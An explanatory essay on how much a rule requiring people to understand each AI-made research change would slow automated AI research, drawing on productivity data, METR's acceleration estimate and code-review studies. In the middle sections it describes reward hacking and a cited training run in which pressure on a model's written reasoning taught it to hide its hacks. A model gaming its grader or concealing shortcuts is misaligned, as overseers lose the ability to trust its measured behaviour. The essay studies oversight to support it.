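# How much would requiring human understanding slow automated AI research?

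## Automated AI research and the proposal to keep people in its path

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to build better AI systems. It includes writing training code, running experiments, reading the results and deciding what to try next. AI systems now write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research. A better system can help build the next one, so improvements build on each other. One proposal for keeping people involved is a comprehension requirement, a rule that a company may not use an AI-made change until a responsible person understands it to a stated depth.

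The speed at which people read and think barely changes from year to year. If a person has to understand every change, research cannot for long move faster than people can follow it. The requirement could therefore turn a potential intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI research at an accelerating rate, into ordinary fast progress. Slowing research this way would also delay its benefits and let rivals gain ground. But the requirement might hardly slow research at all, either because AI systems explain their work well enough for people to keep up or because companies gradually let reviewers sign off without reading. In either case, it would have few drawbacks but would also change little.

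### The feedback loop

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, and there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that the argument relies on this step repeating, with each machine building a successor that is better than it at building machines.

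This process is now usually called recursive self-improvement, a term Ord traces to a 2001 work by Eliezer Yudkowsky. Ord applies the term even when people still do nearly all the work or the gains soon taper off. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses it only for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. By Ord's definition, recursive self-improvement is already under way, but by Anthropic's it has not yet begun, so some public disagreement about it is over what the term means.

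The modern argument requires less than Good's, which assumed a machine that could beat every person at everything. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose 20-odd contributors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, describes a feedback loop. AI systems take over research tasks, which in effect enlarges the research workforce, and that workforce then produces better AI systems, which enlarge it again. The argument depends heavily on how large this workforce could become. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at running costs like today's, a single leading developer's computers could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands the companies now employ.

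A model can improve through more computing power for training and running it, or through software progress, which means gains from better algorithms, data and training methods at a fixed amount of computing power. More computing power requires new chips, factories and power supplies, which take years to build, but a company can use a software improvement in its own research almost at once. For that reason, Chan and colleagues concentrate on an explosion driven by software alone. A comprehension requirement also makes most sense there, because it would add a delay where none exists naturally.

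Chan and colleagues list four obstacles that can slow the loop even without a comprehension requirement: ideas get harder to find, experiments need computing power and data, some tasks resist automation, and some steps take a long time whatever the researcher's skill. They judge the evidence preliminary and mixed, but consistent with the loop overcoming all four. A comprehension requirement would add another task that can't be automated, because a rule would forbid it. It would also lengthen the time for one trip around the loop, which Ord calls the generation time. The growth equations depend heavily on that time.

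### From a pull request to a new model

A company keeps its code in one shared body, the codebase. An engineer or an AI agent works on a separate copy and then submits the differences as a pull request, a proposed code change for review. Automated tests run on the change, and a human or machine reviewer reads it and asks for corrections or accepts it. Merging adds the accepted change to the codebase, where everyone's later work builds on it.

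A training run is the long computation that adjusts a model's internal numbers to fit its training data. Researchers use small runs to test ideas. The large runs that produce a new flagship model can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues.

Together, these steps form a loop. An AI agent writes a pull request that changes how the company filters its training data, and somebody merges it. The next training run uses the new filter, and the resulting model writes later pull requests. New training recipes follow the same path, as do experimental results that colleagues accept and plan around. Each of these is a research change, the general term for a unit of work that alters a company's models, code or beliefs.

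### How much of the work AI does

The most detailed public account of one company is Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* dates to June 4, 2026. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the lines of code that Anthropic merged into production, up from the low single digits before the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have given a higher figure, 90% or more, which also includes scripts and experimental code.

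Output per person rose with it. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls that "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of the company's research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with its newest model as without AI. Anthropic suspects that this estimate is also somewhat high.

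Outsiders disagree about what the eightfold figure means. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that it indicates a helpful technology, not "a great leap". Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, argues that it implies a large speed-up for individual researchers, though he notes that others at METR disagree. To see the reasoning, suppose that writing code once took half of an engineer's time and that every piece of code still needs as much planning, discussion and review as before. Even instant coding could then at most double output. An eightfold rise therefore means that the other work has also sped up, or that engineers now do less of it for each line. Review is part of that other work, and Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck.

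Research is harder to measure than code. In one experiment, Anthropic gave Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week, while the agents reached 97% with 800 cumulative hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March.

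OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published on November 18, reported that agents finished 46% of research tasks unaided, among tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, as Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of finished models. Agents needed more help with longer tasks. Kahn (2026) noted in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that people had stepped in at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

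At both companies, people still choose which problems to work on and decide which results to trust. OpenAI described this division of labor in an earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 6, 2026), and cautioned that overall progress had probably sped up by less than its counts of activity had risen. A comprehension requirement would therefore set how closely people must examine work they already receive, at a time when the amount of that work is multiplying.

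### Whether the models are improving faster

Merged lines and finished tasks measure activity, which can increase without models improving any faster. The best evidence on how fast the models are improving is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, a small METR team reviewed internal data on performance, computing power, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. The team concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

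That estimate rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks on one scale. Since October 2025 the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The real uncertainty is wider, because other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, as Lorica (2026) pointed out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Most of the tasks also have clear right answers, which much real research lacks.

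METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the current acceleration. It tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. Outsiders cannot check that guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

Taken at face value, the central figures imply that Anthropic's pace has doubled from 1 to 2, with AI supplying 0.8 of the increase. A comprehension requirement strict enough to cancel all the help from AI would therefore reduce the pace to about 1.2. That is roughly the largest slowdown the rule could cause today, and it is substantial, but progress would still be fast. More is at stake in later rounds of AI speeding up AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation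 reaches superintelligence within a year.

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, also explains why researchers' work must have sped up far more than progress in their models. Capability depends on both computing power and software, so doubling the overall pace requires software to progress two to three times as fast. Software progress in turn depends on both experiments and labour. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that number, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings her estimate for today to about ten times. She calls the number very uncertain, though it is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff informally report. If it is roughly right, the amount of work that people have to understand has grown by closer to ten times than two.

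Small differences in these estimates already affect whether Anthropic has met a threshold in its safety policy. The company meets the policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest earlier rate and AI is the plausible cause. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR, which had read the private version of the same report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In early November Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it "may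 imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Based on METR's assessment and the policy's wording, Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it.

### From human approval to human understanding

Calls to require human involvement in AI self-improvement predate most of these numbers. In March 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, issued a statement in Beijing that listed red lines for AI development. Signatories included Bengio, Hinton, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao. One red line ruled out AI systems that replicate or upgrade themselves without "explicit human approval and assistance". This also covered creating new AI systems of similar or greater ability, which is the goal of automated AI research.

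A person can approve something without understanding it. A company could satisfy the wording of the Beijing statement with an engineer who clicks "accept" on each pull request, or with an executive who signs off on a training run after reading a one-page summary. The red line would still keep a person who can refuse and who answers for the decision, but it would hardly slow the research, because this kind of approval takes very little time.

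Bodkin (2026) asks for more, out of concern about errors rather than speed. AI agents write the code for experiments, including experiments on whether a model is safe. No written specification captures everything the researcher meant, so judging whether the code does what it should takes expertise. Bodkin argues that researchers can't count on mistakes surfacing in the results, because repeated testing removes only the errors that the tests can detect. For example, a bug in the scoring code of an experiment like Anthropic's on weak supervisors could inflate the scores of some techniques and lower the scores of better ones. The tests would still pass because the data flows where it should. Researchers are also quicker to investigate a disappointing result than a pleasing one. Bodkin concludes that until automated checks prove reliable, teams should understand the code well enough to know that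 it does what they intended.

In this argument, the effect on pace is a side benefit. If companies keep requiring human understanding, AI research can accelerate only as far as people can follow it, though Bodkin does not estimate how far that is. The goals of catching errors and slowing research also conflict. A tool that let people understand a change in a tenth of the time would help them catch errors, but it would also remove most of the slowdown. More direct ways to slow AI research include the monthly limits on capability gains and the enforced pauses that Ord mentions, or a fixed waiting period before a new model may work on its successors. The advantage of a comprehension requirement over these is that people use the added time to learn what the company is building.

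How much a requirement for human understanding would slow research depends first on how much of the work it covers. Bodkin would have expert reviewers concentrate on the most important code, which is sensible if the aim is to catch dangerous mistakes with a limited staff. This approach is less effective at slowing research, because the rest of the work could still proceed at machine speed.

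## What has to be understood, by whom and at what point

A rule that a person must understand each AI-made change doesn't specify how large a change is, how well the person must understand it, whether one person or a whole team must understand it, or when they must do so. Depending on these details, the rule could add ten minutes or several days to each change.

Suppose a model in training has learned to cheat on coding tasks by writing programs that pass the tests without solving the problem. This is an example of reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well on a check without doing what the check is meant to measure. An AI agent proposes changing the training recipe so that a second model, the grader, reads what the first model writes and subtracts points for signs of a shortcut. The pull request is forty lines long, and in a small test run the model mentions shortcuts far less often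 than before. Whether the company may use the change depends on which version of the rule it follows.

### Approval, verification and comprehension

Approval is only permission to proceed. Verification means confirming, by any reliable method, that a change does what its author says. Comprehension means knowing how and why the change works.

Ordinary code review at Google combines three checks. One engineer confirms that the code does what its author claims and that others can understand it. An owner of that part of the codebase agrees that the code belongs there, and someone trained in the programming language approves the code's style. One person usually does all three. Google cares more about whether people can understand the code than about catching bugs, because engineers read code many more times than they write it.

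Automated research can find changes that work without anyone understanding why they work. Fortune (2026) described a system built by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an agent edits a single file and a single testable metric measures the result. The agent ran about 700 experiments without human involvement, keeping or discarding each change by its score, and made code that Karpathy had already tuned 11% faster, according to the newsletter The AI Corner. The AI company Prime Intellect took stacks of changes that its agents had proposed and removed the changes one at a time, a method that can show which ones the result needs but not why they help.

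People can still come to understand a result later, sometimes with little effort. For example, the agent found that Karpathy had left out a multiplier, which caused the model to spread its attention over too many earlier words. An expert can follow that explanation without repeating any of the experiments. In other cases, people never fully understand the result. Carter's *The Legibility Problem* gives the example of the diabetes drug metformin, which millions of people have taken over some 70 years although nobody fully understands how it works.

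A change can be well understood and still be wrong. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that independent auditors question researchers about their work. In one of its fictional grading examples, a benchmark score swings by six points, and the engineer reruns the test, gets a normal result and ships the report without finding the cause. The reasoning is weak, since a normal second run doesn't show that the first was wrong. The engineer still passes, because they can explain what the team did and what it still doesn't know. A company that wants its changes to be right therefore needs to verify them as well as understand them.

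It also needs someone with the power to refuse. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight of AI research as understanding the process and exercising informed control over it. Under that definition, a reviewer who understands the grader but cannot block it lacks the control that oversight requires.

### How much counts as one change

The smallest unit a reviewer could be required to understand is the line of code. Google tells its reviewers to look at every line they are responsible for and make sure they understand what all the code does, though they may skim data files and generated code. That exception is harmless when "generated code" means the mechanical output of a tool, but if a company extended it to everything its AI agents write, it would exempt most of the codebase.

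The open-source compiler project LLVM already requires human understanding of each pull request. Contributors may use any AI tool they like, but they must read everything it produces before asking others to review it, and they must be able to answer questions about it. The rule also bans agents that act in the project's online spaces without human approval. It is mainly meant to protect maintainers' time, but it also addresses the problem that an AI-written change can be submitted without anyone understanding it. When people wrote all the code, at least the author normally understood each change.

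Bodkin and colleagues choose a much larger unit, the contribution. They define it as a meaningful piece of research work that changes the organization's products or beliefs and for which a person or team is accountable. A contribution may consist of hundreds of code changes or agent runs. In the grader example, it includes the grader's instructions, the code that assembles the text the grader reads, the test run and the conclusion that the penalty works. The forty-line pull request might touch only the scoring formula, so somebody could understand every line of it and still not know what the grader reads.

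Another of their fictional cases shows how a mistake can survive piecemeal review. A team of five builds a tool that compares training set-ups and automatically promotes the best model. Agents write about 70% of the code, colleagues review every pull request and all the tests pass. When an auditor asks how the tool treats runs that stop early, the team lead says it excludes them. In fact it gives them the median score of the completed runs, so it could pick a crashed run as the best. An invented case isn't evidence of how often this happens, but it is plausible that reviewing one pull request at a time would miss an error in what the tool does as a whole.

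The unit also determines how the work the rule requires grows. If agents write eight times as much code to carry out the same number of ideas, a line-by-line rule requires eight times as much reading. The work needed to understand whole contributions would grow much less, because it depends mainly on how many separate ideas the company pursues.

### How deep the understanding must go

People can know what a change is for, explain how it works, or predict how it will fail. Bodkin and colleagues set different depths for different parts of the work, in three tiers:

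- **Deep understanding** covers the architecture and design, the behavior of the implementation, and the process that led to it.
- **Familiarity** is enough for the key findings and the analysis of results. Researchers must know how they obtained the numbers and which anomalies turned up.
- **Limited understanding** is acceptable for the model's internals and the root causes of its behavior. Nobody has to explain these any better than the industry as a whole can.

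To meet the standard for deep understanding of an implementation, a team must explain why the code works and what its edge cases and failure modes are, and must distinguish what people specified from what the agents delivered. The team therefore has to predict how its code could fail, but not how a model trained with that code will behave.

Another approach is to set the minimum understanding a person needs to oversee the work, which Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call the cognitive integrity threshold. They define it for a particular role by three abilities: checking an output beyond whether it looks plausible, reconstructing the reasoning under time pressure, and recognizing when to stop and escalate. Strength in one cannot make up for weakness in another. The threshold is lower than the ability to do the whole job by hand. A programmer may forget a language's syntax but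 must still know what the code assumes, which conditions must always hold, and how the code can fail.

Lin and colleagues argue that oversight collapses at a threshold instead of fading gradually. While everything runs normally, the AI makes up for whatever the person no longer understands. The gap becomes visible only when something breaks and the person has to work out which assumption failed. Better AI can make this worse, because rare failures give people little practice at diagnosing them. Ordinary performance figures are unlikely to reveal the loss of understanding. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) points out that evaluations focus mostly on how well a person and an AI perform together now, and far less on whether the person stays competent.

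### Whether the minimum can be measured

These abilities can be tested. Lin and colleagues suggest that software engineers, working without AI help, diagnose planted bugs, trace the causes of past incidents, and explain the reasons for an extension to the code before writing it. But the paper gives no data and no score below which oversight fails. Showing that a threshold exists would require testing people at many levels of understanding and finding a level below which the number of errors they catch drops suddenly. Without that evidence, a company can still set a pass mark, but the mark is a judgment about acceptable risk.

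Even a good test is imprecise at a practical length. Suppose an engineer finds 16 of 20 planted bugs. The best estimate of the detection rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%. Narrowing it to five percentage points either way would take about 250 bugs. A company could test a whole department with that many bugs, but hardly each reviewer.

European regulators also have to choose how to test for understanding. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people who oversee high-risk AI systems be able to understand what the systems can and can't do. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) compares two ways to check this. An assessor could use a checklist of items such as whether the overseer has received adequate training. Or researchers could watch overseers at work for a set time and record whether they notice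 faulty outputs and override them correctly. The checklist takes less work, but an overseer can complete the training without learning anything from it.

Bodkin and colleagues rely on an oral examination with written grading criteria, which nobody has yet tried at a frontier company. In their proposed pilot, auditors would grade separately and should agree at least 90% of the time. That would show that the grading is consistent, but two auditors could agree and both overrate a team. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that if the pilot found no gaps, it would not show whether the staff understood their work or the examination was ineffective.

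The threshold describes a person's ability in a role, whereas a comprehension requirement applies to each change. An engineer who would find every planted bug may never have opened the grader's pull request. Lin and colleagues' tests are therefore better suited to deciding who may review changes, and a company would still need questions about each particular change.

### Who must understand it

Under LLVM's rule, the contributor is always the author and is fully accountable. This makes responsibility clear, but it is demanding for one person when agents do long stretches of work. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write that to approve an agent's work effectively, a person has to judge each decision as an expert in the task, guard against unintended outcomes, and keep track of the agent's goals, plan and past actions. They argue that current interfaces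 do not support all this.

Bodkin and colleagues let a team share the understanding, as long as at least one member can answer questions about each important aspect. In the grader example, one person could know the scoring code, another the grader's instructions and a third the test run. This is faster and closer to how research teams already work, but it can leave gaps between the parts. Willison (2026) relays an account by the software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey of a student team that, by its seventh or eighth week, could no longer make simple changes without breaking something. Nobody could explain why the team had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together, which was a bigger problem than the messy code the students blamed.

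A collective rule therefore has to require someone to understand how the parts connect, which Bodkin and colleagues include under architecture and design. It must also account for experts leaving. For important systems, Bodkin and colleagues suggest giving the remaining team two months to recover an expert's knowledge if it wants to keep building on that work.

### When they must understand it

A company could require understanding before it merges a change, before it starts a large training run, or before it releases the finished model. A check before merging gives the most protection, because no later work depends on the change yet. It is also the most disruptive, since an agent that needs the change may have to wait.

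If the check comes before a large training run, agents can experiment freely until then. People would need to understand only the changes worth keeping from Karpathy's roughly 700 experiments, and they could review them while the agents continue. But changes pile up, and by the time somebody objects to the grader, a month of other experiments may have relied on it.

Requiring understanding only at release saves the most time but does little to slow the feedback loop. As Bodkin and colleagues point out, companies use new models internally before releasing them, so a model could help build its successor before anyone had to explain how the company made the earlier model. Mistakes are also expensive to fix at that stage, because removing a flaw from a trained model can mean retraining it. Their own scheme examines selected contributions after the work is done, but it counts only what people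 understood when they approved the work.

### The objection that nobody understands neural networks

A rule that people must understand AI research can be both meaningful and possible to follow even if nobody can explain how a large neural network produces its answers, because reviewers are usually looking at a change to how the company trains the model. People can understand a data filter, a learning rate or a penalty even though the resulting network contains billions of numbers. They can know what the filter removes, why the team expects it to help and what the experiments found. AI researchers worked this way long before agents wrote their code, and this is why Bodkin and colleagues exempt the model's internals.

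Access to a neural network's internals would not remove the difficulty. Anyone could in principle rewrite the network as an enormous tree of "if" statements, but *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) argues that people would be able to read the tree but still would not understand it.

The exemption limits what the rule can guarantee, because people can know what they did to a model and what they measured without knowing what else the model learned. Google designed Gemini's whole training process, but interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind, who study what happens inside models, reported with surprise that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from its early training on text and example answers. Later stages such as reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards, appeared to matter less.

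The exemption could also grow. Its standard is the industry's prevailing understanding. If AI systems develop a theory of training that no person can follow, that standard will stay the same, but more of the reasons for each change will fall outside it. Carter worries about this in science generally, where AI systems may express discoveries in concepts that do not map onto human ones. Understanding an algorithm takes less intelligence than inventing it, but *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* notes that even understanding could be beyond the smartest person. A comprehension requirement would then block any change that no one could understand, unless the company moved it into the exempt tier.

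### One change under three rules

The table combines the four choices into three possible rules for the grader. The times are invented to illustrate how much they can vary from rule to rule.

| | Weak rule | Middle rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Pull request | Whole contribution | Whole contribution and the parts of the recipe it affects |
| Depth | Approve after the tests pass | Explain the design, code and results | Also predict how the trained model could go wrong |
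| Holder | Any engineer | The team collectively | One named person |
| Moment | Before merging | Before a large training run | Before merging |
| Staff time | 10 minutes | 4 hours | 24 hours, plus another test run |

Under the weak rule, the reviewer must be able to say what the change is for, whether the tests passed and whether the test run improved. The purpose is good, the tests passed and mentions of shortcuts fell sharply in the test run, so the company merges the change.

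The middle rule requires the team to say exactly what text the grader reads, how it recognizes a shortcut, and how the agent measured the improvement. Suppose the team finds that the grader reads the model's written reasoning as well as its finished program, and that the agent measured improvement by counting how often the model mentioned shortcuts. The team then has reason to doubt the result, because a model can stop mentioning shortcuts but keep taking them.

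Under the strict rule, the named reviewer must also say how the model might avoid the penalty without becoming more honest, what evidence would show that this had happened, and what result would make the company drop the change. Meeting this requirement means counting shortcuts in the programs themselves and running a comparison in which the grader cannot see the reasoning.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a similar case in which a small training run, not part of any production model, put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. Language about hacking fell by 61%, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention grew from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests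 that the pressure had taught the model not to mention its hacks.

A reviewer under the weak rule would have seen the 61% fall and taken it for success. A reviewer who knew what the grader read would have had enough reason to suspect a problem, and the strict reviewer's extra tests would have measured the damage. None of this requires knowing how the network learned to hide its shortcuts, though even a strict reviewer can test only for failures that somebody thinks of. At the table's invented rates, forty such changes a month would take about seven hours of staff time under the weak rule, one full-time employee under the middle rule and six employees under the strict rule.

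## How fast people can review AI-written work

The staff times in that table are illustrative, but engineers have timed reviews of ordinary software since the 1970s. Their measurements give a rough idea of a company's comprehension capacity, the number of research changes its staff can understand in a given time.

### Reading speed before AI

Michael Fagan, who introduced formal code inspections at IBM, reported in 1976 that inspectors covered roughly 100 to 150 lines an hour. In *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, Kemerer and Paulk (2009) compared reading speeds across two sets of 371 and 246 programs, whose authors had reviewed their own code and recorded the defects they found. They concluded that 200 lines an hour or less was an effective rate. Reviewers working at that rate caught more than half of the defects in their code but still missed many. People probably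 need longer to read code that somebody else wrote.

In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (2013), Bacchelli and Bird report that code reviewers at Microsoft named understanding the change as their main difficulty. Bodkin and colleagues cite this result when they call code review "fundamentally a comprehension activity".

In the open-source AI projects that Bodkin and colleagues analyzed, the median regular contributor submitted about 6,300 lines in the first quarter of 2024 and 17,700 in the second quarter of 2026. At 200 lines an hour, a colleague would have needed 31 hours to read all of the 2024 code and 89 hours to read all of the 2026 code, or 6% and 17% of a full-time job. If output instead rose eightfold from the 2024 level, as the typical engineer's merged code has at Anthropic, the reading would take 250 hours a quarter, nearly half of a full-time job.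 These line counts include generated files that nobody would read closely. Reading everything carefully therefore still looks possible at today's volumes, but it would take up a large part of the working week.

### Slower review or less review

When AI agents produce much more code, a firm can let changes wait for a reviewer or stop sending some of them for review. Most firms let them wait in the largest study, *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, by the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026). The study covers about 700,000 workers at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026, using data from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering work. Because firms adopted AI tools at different times, Chen and Stratton could compare the change at each firm after adoption with the change over the same months at firms that had not yet adopted them.

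After firms adopted coding agents, their engineers added 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests. But Chen and Stratton found no statistically significant rise in the number of tickets or whole projects that teams completed, and could rule out a rise larger than 12%. They also found no sign that each ticket now represented more work. They attribute the gap to review, which took longer and led to more comments and more changes being sent back for revision.

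The economists revised the paper on November 14, with data to August 2026 from 655 firms. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, summarizes the new figures: 44% more lines, 36% more pull requests, and 56% more time between submitting a change and getting approval. Changes waited about 60% longer for a reviewer to start, and the review itself took almost 59% longer. Resolved tickets rose by 13.7%, which is borderline statistically significant. That is above the 12% ceiling in the August version, so the earlier finding of no extra output seems to depend on which firms and months the sample covers. Newer agents may also be better at producing work that passes review. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found a similar gap after release. The number of new apps in four large marketplaces rose moderately but total usage did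 not, which they also attribute to human bottlenecks.

One software company mostly chose to send fewer changes to human reviewers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double, within twelve months, the number of pull requests each merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests there from January 2024 to April 2026. By the tenth month, the average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as before the target. AI accounts for at least about a 1.5-fold increase, and possibly for the full 2.09-fold increase.

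The company also had more people submitting code, so total volume grew 3.1 times, while the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The company used automated reviewers to make up the difference. These reviewed 19% of pull requests before the target and 84% by the end, while the share reviewed by at least one human fell from 89% to 68%.

Changes that still received a careful human review moved slowly. Before the surge, nine in ten pull requests with a written comment from a person were finished within about 63 hours of the first saved change. That figure reached 114 hours at its worst and was still around 73 in 2026. The company-wide figure recovered because fewer changes went through careful human review. He and his colleagues conclude that the company kept up by routing work around human review, which got no faster.

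Woodruff had argued that most teams approve work with little real review, but he withdrew the claim after reading the revised Harvard paper. At the firms in that paper, coding time fell by an estimated 23% and review time rose by 43%. He notes that these firms may be more disciplined than most, since they pay to measure their engineers. They are still the better guide for a company under a comprehension requirement, which would forbid the shortcut that the other company took.

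### How much each reviewer takes in

The company with the doubling target also provides the closest thing to a direct measurement of review capacity. Its median reviewer left written comments on about three pull requests a month both before and after the surge, while approvals without comments roughly doubled. Across the company, the share of pull requests with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Given the growth in pull requests and reviewers, that fall implies that commented reviews per reviewer rose by only about a tenth, while the number of pull requests each reviewer handled doubled.

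The median pull request had also grown, from 35 lines to 61. Each reviewer would therefore have needed about three and a half times as long as before to give every line the same attention. Some reviewers may have read much more than they commented on, since a person can study a change closely and find nothing to say. Others may have commented on one line and skipped the rest.

People could review more than three a month, since nobody at the company had to comment on more than they chose to. Experiments by Mosier and colleagues (1996), cited by Bodkin and colleagues, found that people check automated work more thoroughly when they feel accountable for the decision. A company that required understanding, and gave staff time for it, would get more careful reviews from the same people.

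AI review tools might not help people review each line of code any faster. In the revised Harvard figures, review labor rose by 43% and lines of code by 44%, so each line took about as much human effort as before. By then, 79% of the firms had adopted AI review tools. If those tools had greatly sped up human reading, review labor should have grown more slowly than the code. This comparison is crude because it uses two separate estimates, each with its own error.

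Hiring increases review capacity only gradually, because reviewers need to know the system that a change affects. In the Harvard data, people already familiar with the code did 83% of reviews. Woodruff infers that review capacity depends on how many people in a firm understand each part of its software, and that a firm can't increase this number quickly. At first, a new employee adds to the work of the people who already understand the software.

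Bodkin and colleagues examined public code from open-source AI projects at 224 organizations, comparing early 2024 with the period from October 2025 to June 2026. In early 2024, human reviewers left about four comments per thousand lines on the changes they reviewed. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36% of that level for pull requests with traces of AI use and to 46% for the rest.

Much of that fall reflects larger pull requests. Dividing the study's line counts by its pull-request counts gives an average reviewed change of about 370 lines in early 2024. By June 2026 the average was about 600 lines without traces of AI and 770 with them. Comments per reviewed pull request fell by only about a quarter, from roughly 1.45 to 1.1 in both groups. The line counts also include generated files and code copied from other projects, which lower the number of comments per line without adding to what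 reviewers need to understand.

The comparison between the two groups is also weak. Only 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI use by the end, and many coding tools leave no trace, so the group without traces surely includes much AI-written code. That could explain why comments fell in both groups.

Whether anyone reviewed a change depended more on how many changes its author submitted. For ordinary accounts without traces of AI use, a person other than the author reviewed close to 80% of merged changes throughout the period. The study also examined 42 accounts that had merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter, usually a sign of automation. People reviewed about half of those accounts' changes in early 2024 but only 20% in June 2026. Among projects active for the whole period, the June figure was 44%, so much of the drop comes from newer projects entering the data.

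### Whether more defects got through

At the company with the doubling target, the share of changes that engineers later had to undo stayed flat or fell slightly, even as human review decreased. The share of changes that merged held fairly steady. Engineers who merged an AI-written change were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the same codebase over the next two weeks. The revised Harvard paper likewise found no significant change in bug reports per developer.

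These measures can't show that the missing human attention never mattered. Engineers undo a change only when someone notices a serious enough problem soon enough, and He and colleagues point out that their counts miss outages, hidden defects and code that becomes hard to maintain. Safer changes might also be more likely to be labeled as AI-written. The Harvard paper has no data on outages either, but one of the 21 engineers interviewed for it described outages that AI-written changes had caused, after which the firm required a senior engineer to approve any AI-generated code.

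McIntosh and colleagues (2014), cited by Bodkin and colleagues, found that how much people took part in reviews predicted the number of defects after release, which suggests that human attention does catch defects. The company's flat figures are therefore consistent with automated reviewers now catching some of what people used to catch, and with damage too slow to show up in two years of data. We can learn little from the figures about whether anybody still understands the code.

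### Whether reviewers lose the skill

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives a reason to expect reviewers' ability to decline, rather than stay fixed as this section has assumed so far. In industrial plants, automation takes over routine control and leaves a person to watch the system and step in when it fails. Stepping in takes skill, which fades without the practice that routine control provided. Bainbridge added that the first operators of an automated plant can manage because they once ran it by hand, but their successors will not have that experience. Senior AI researchers today are in the position of those first operators, because they learned to judge training code by writing it.

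In randomized experiments on how AI assistance affects learning, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with a software library they had not used before. Half had an AI assistant, and everyone then took a quiz without it. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the widest gap on questions about debugging. The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster. Within that group, people who asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who handed over the work. Shen, who works at Anthropic, told Scientific American that people should use AI to deepen their thinking, not to avoid thinking.

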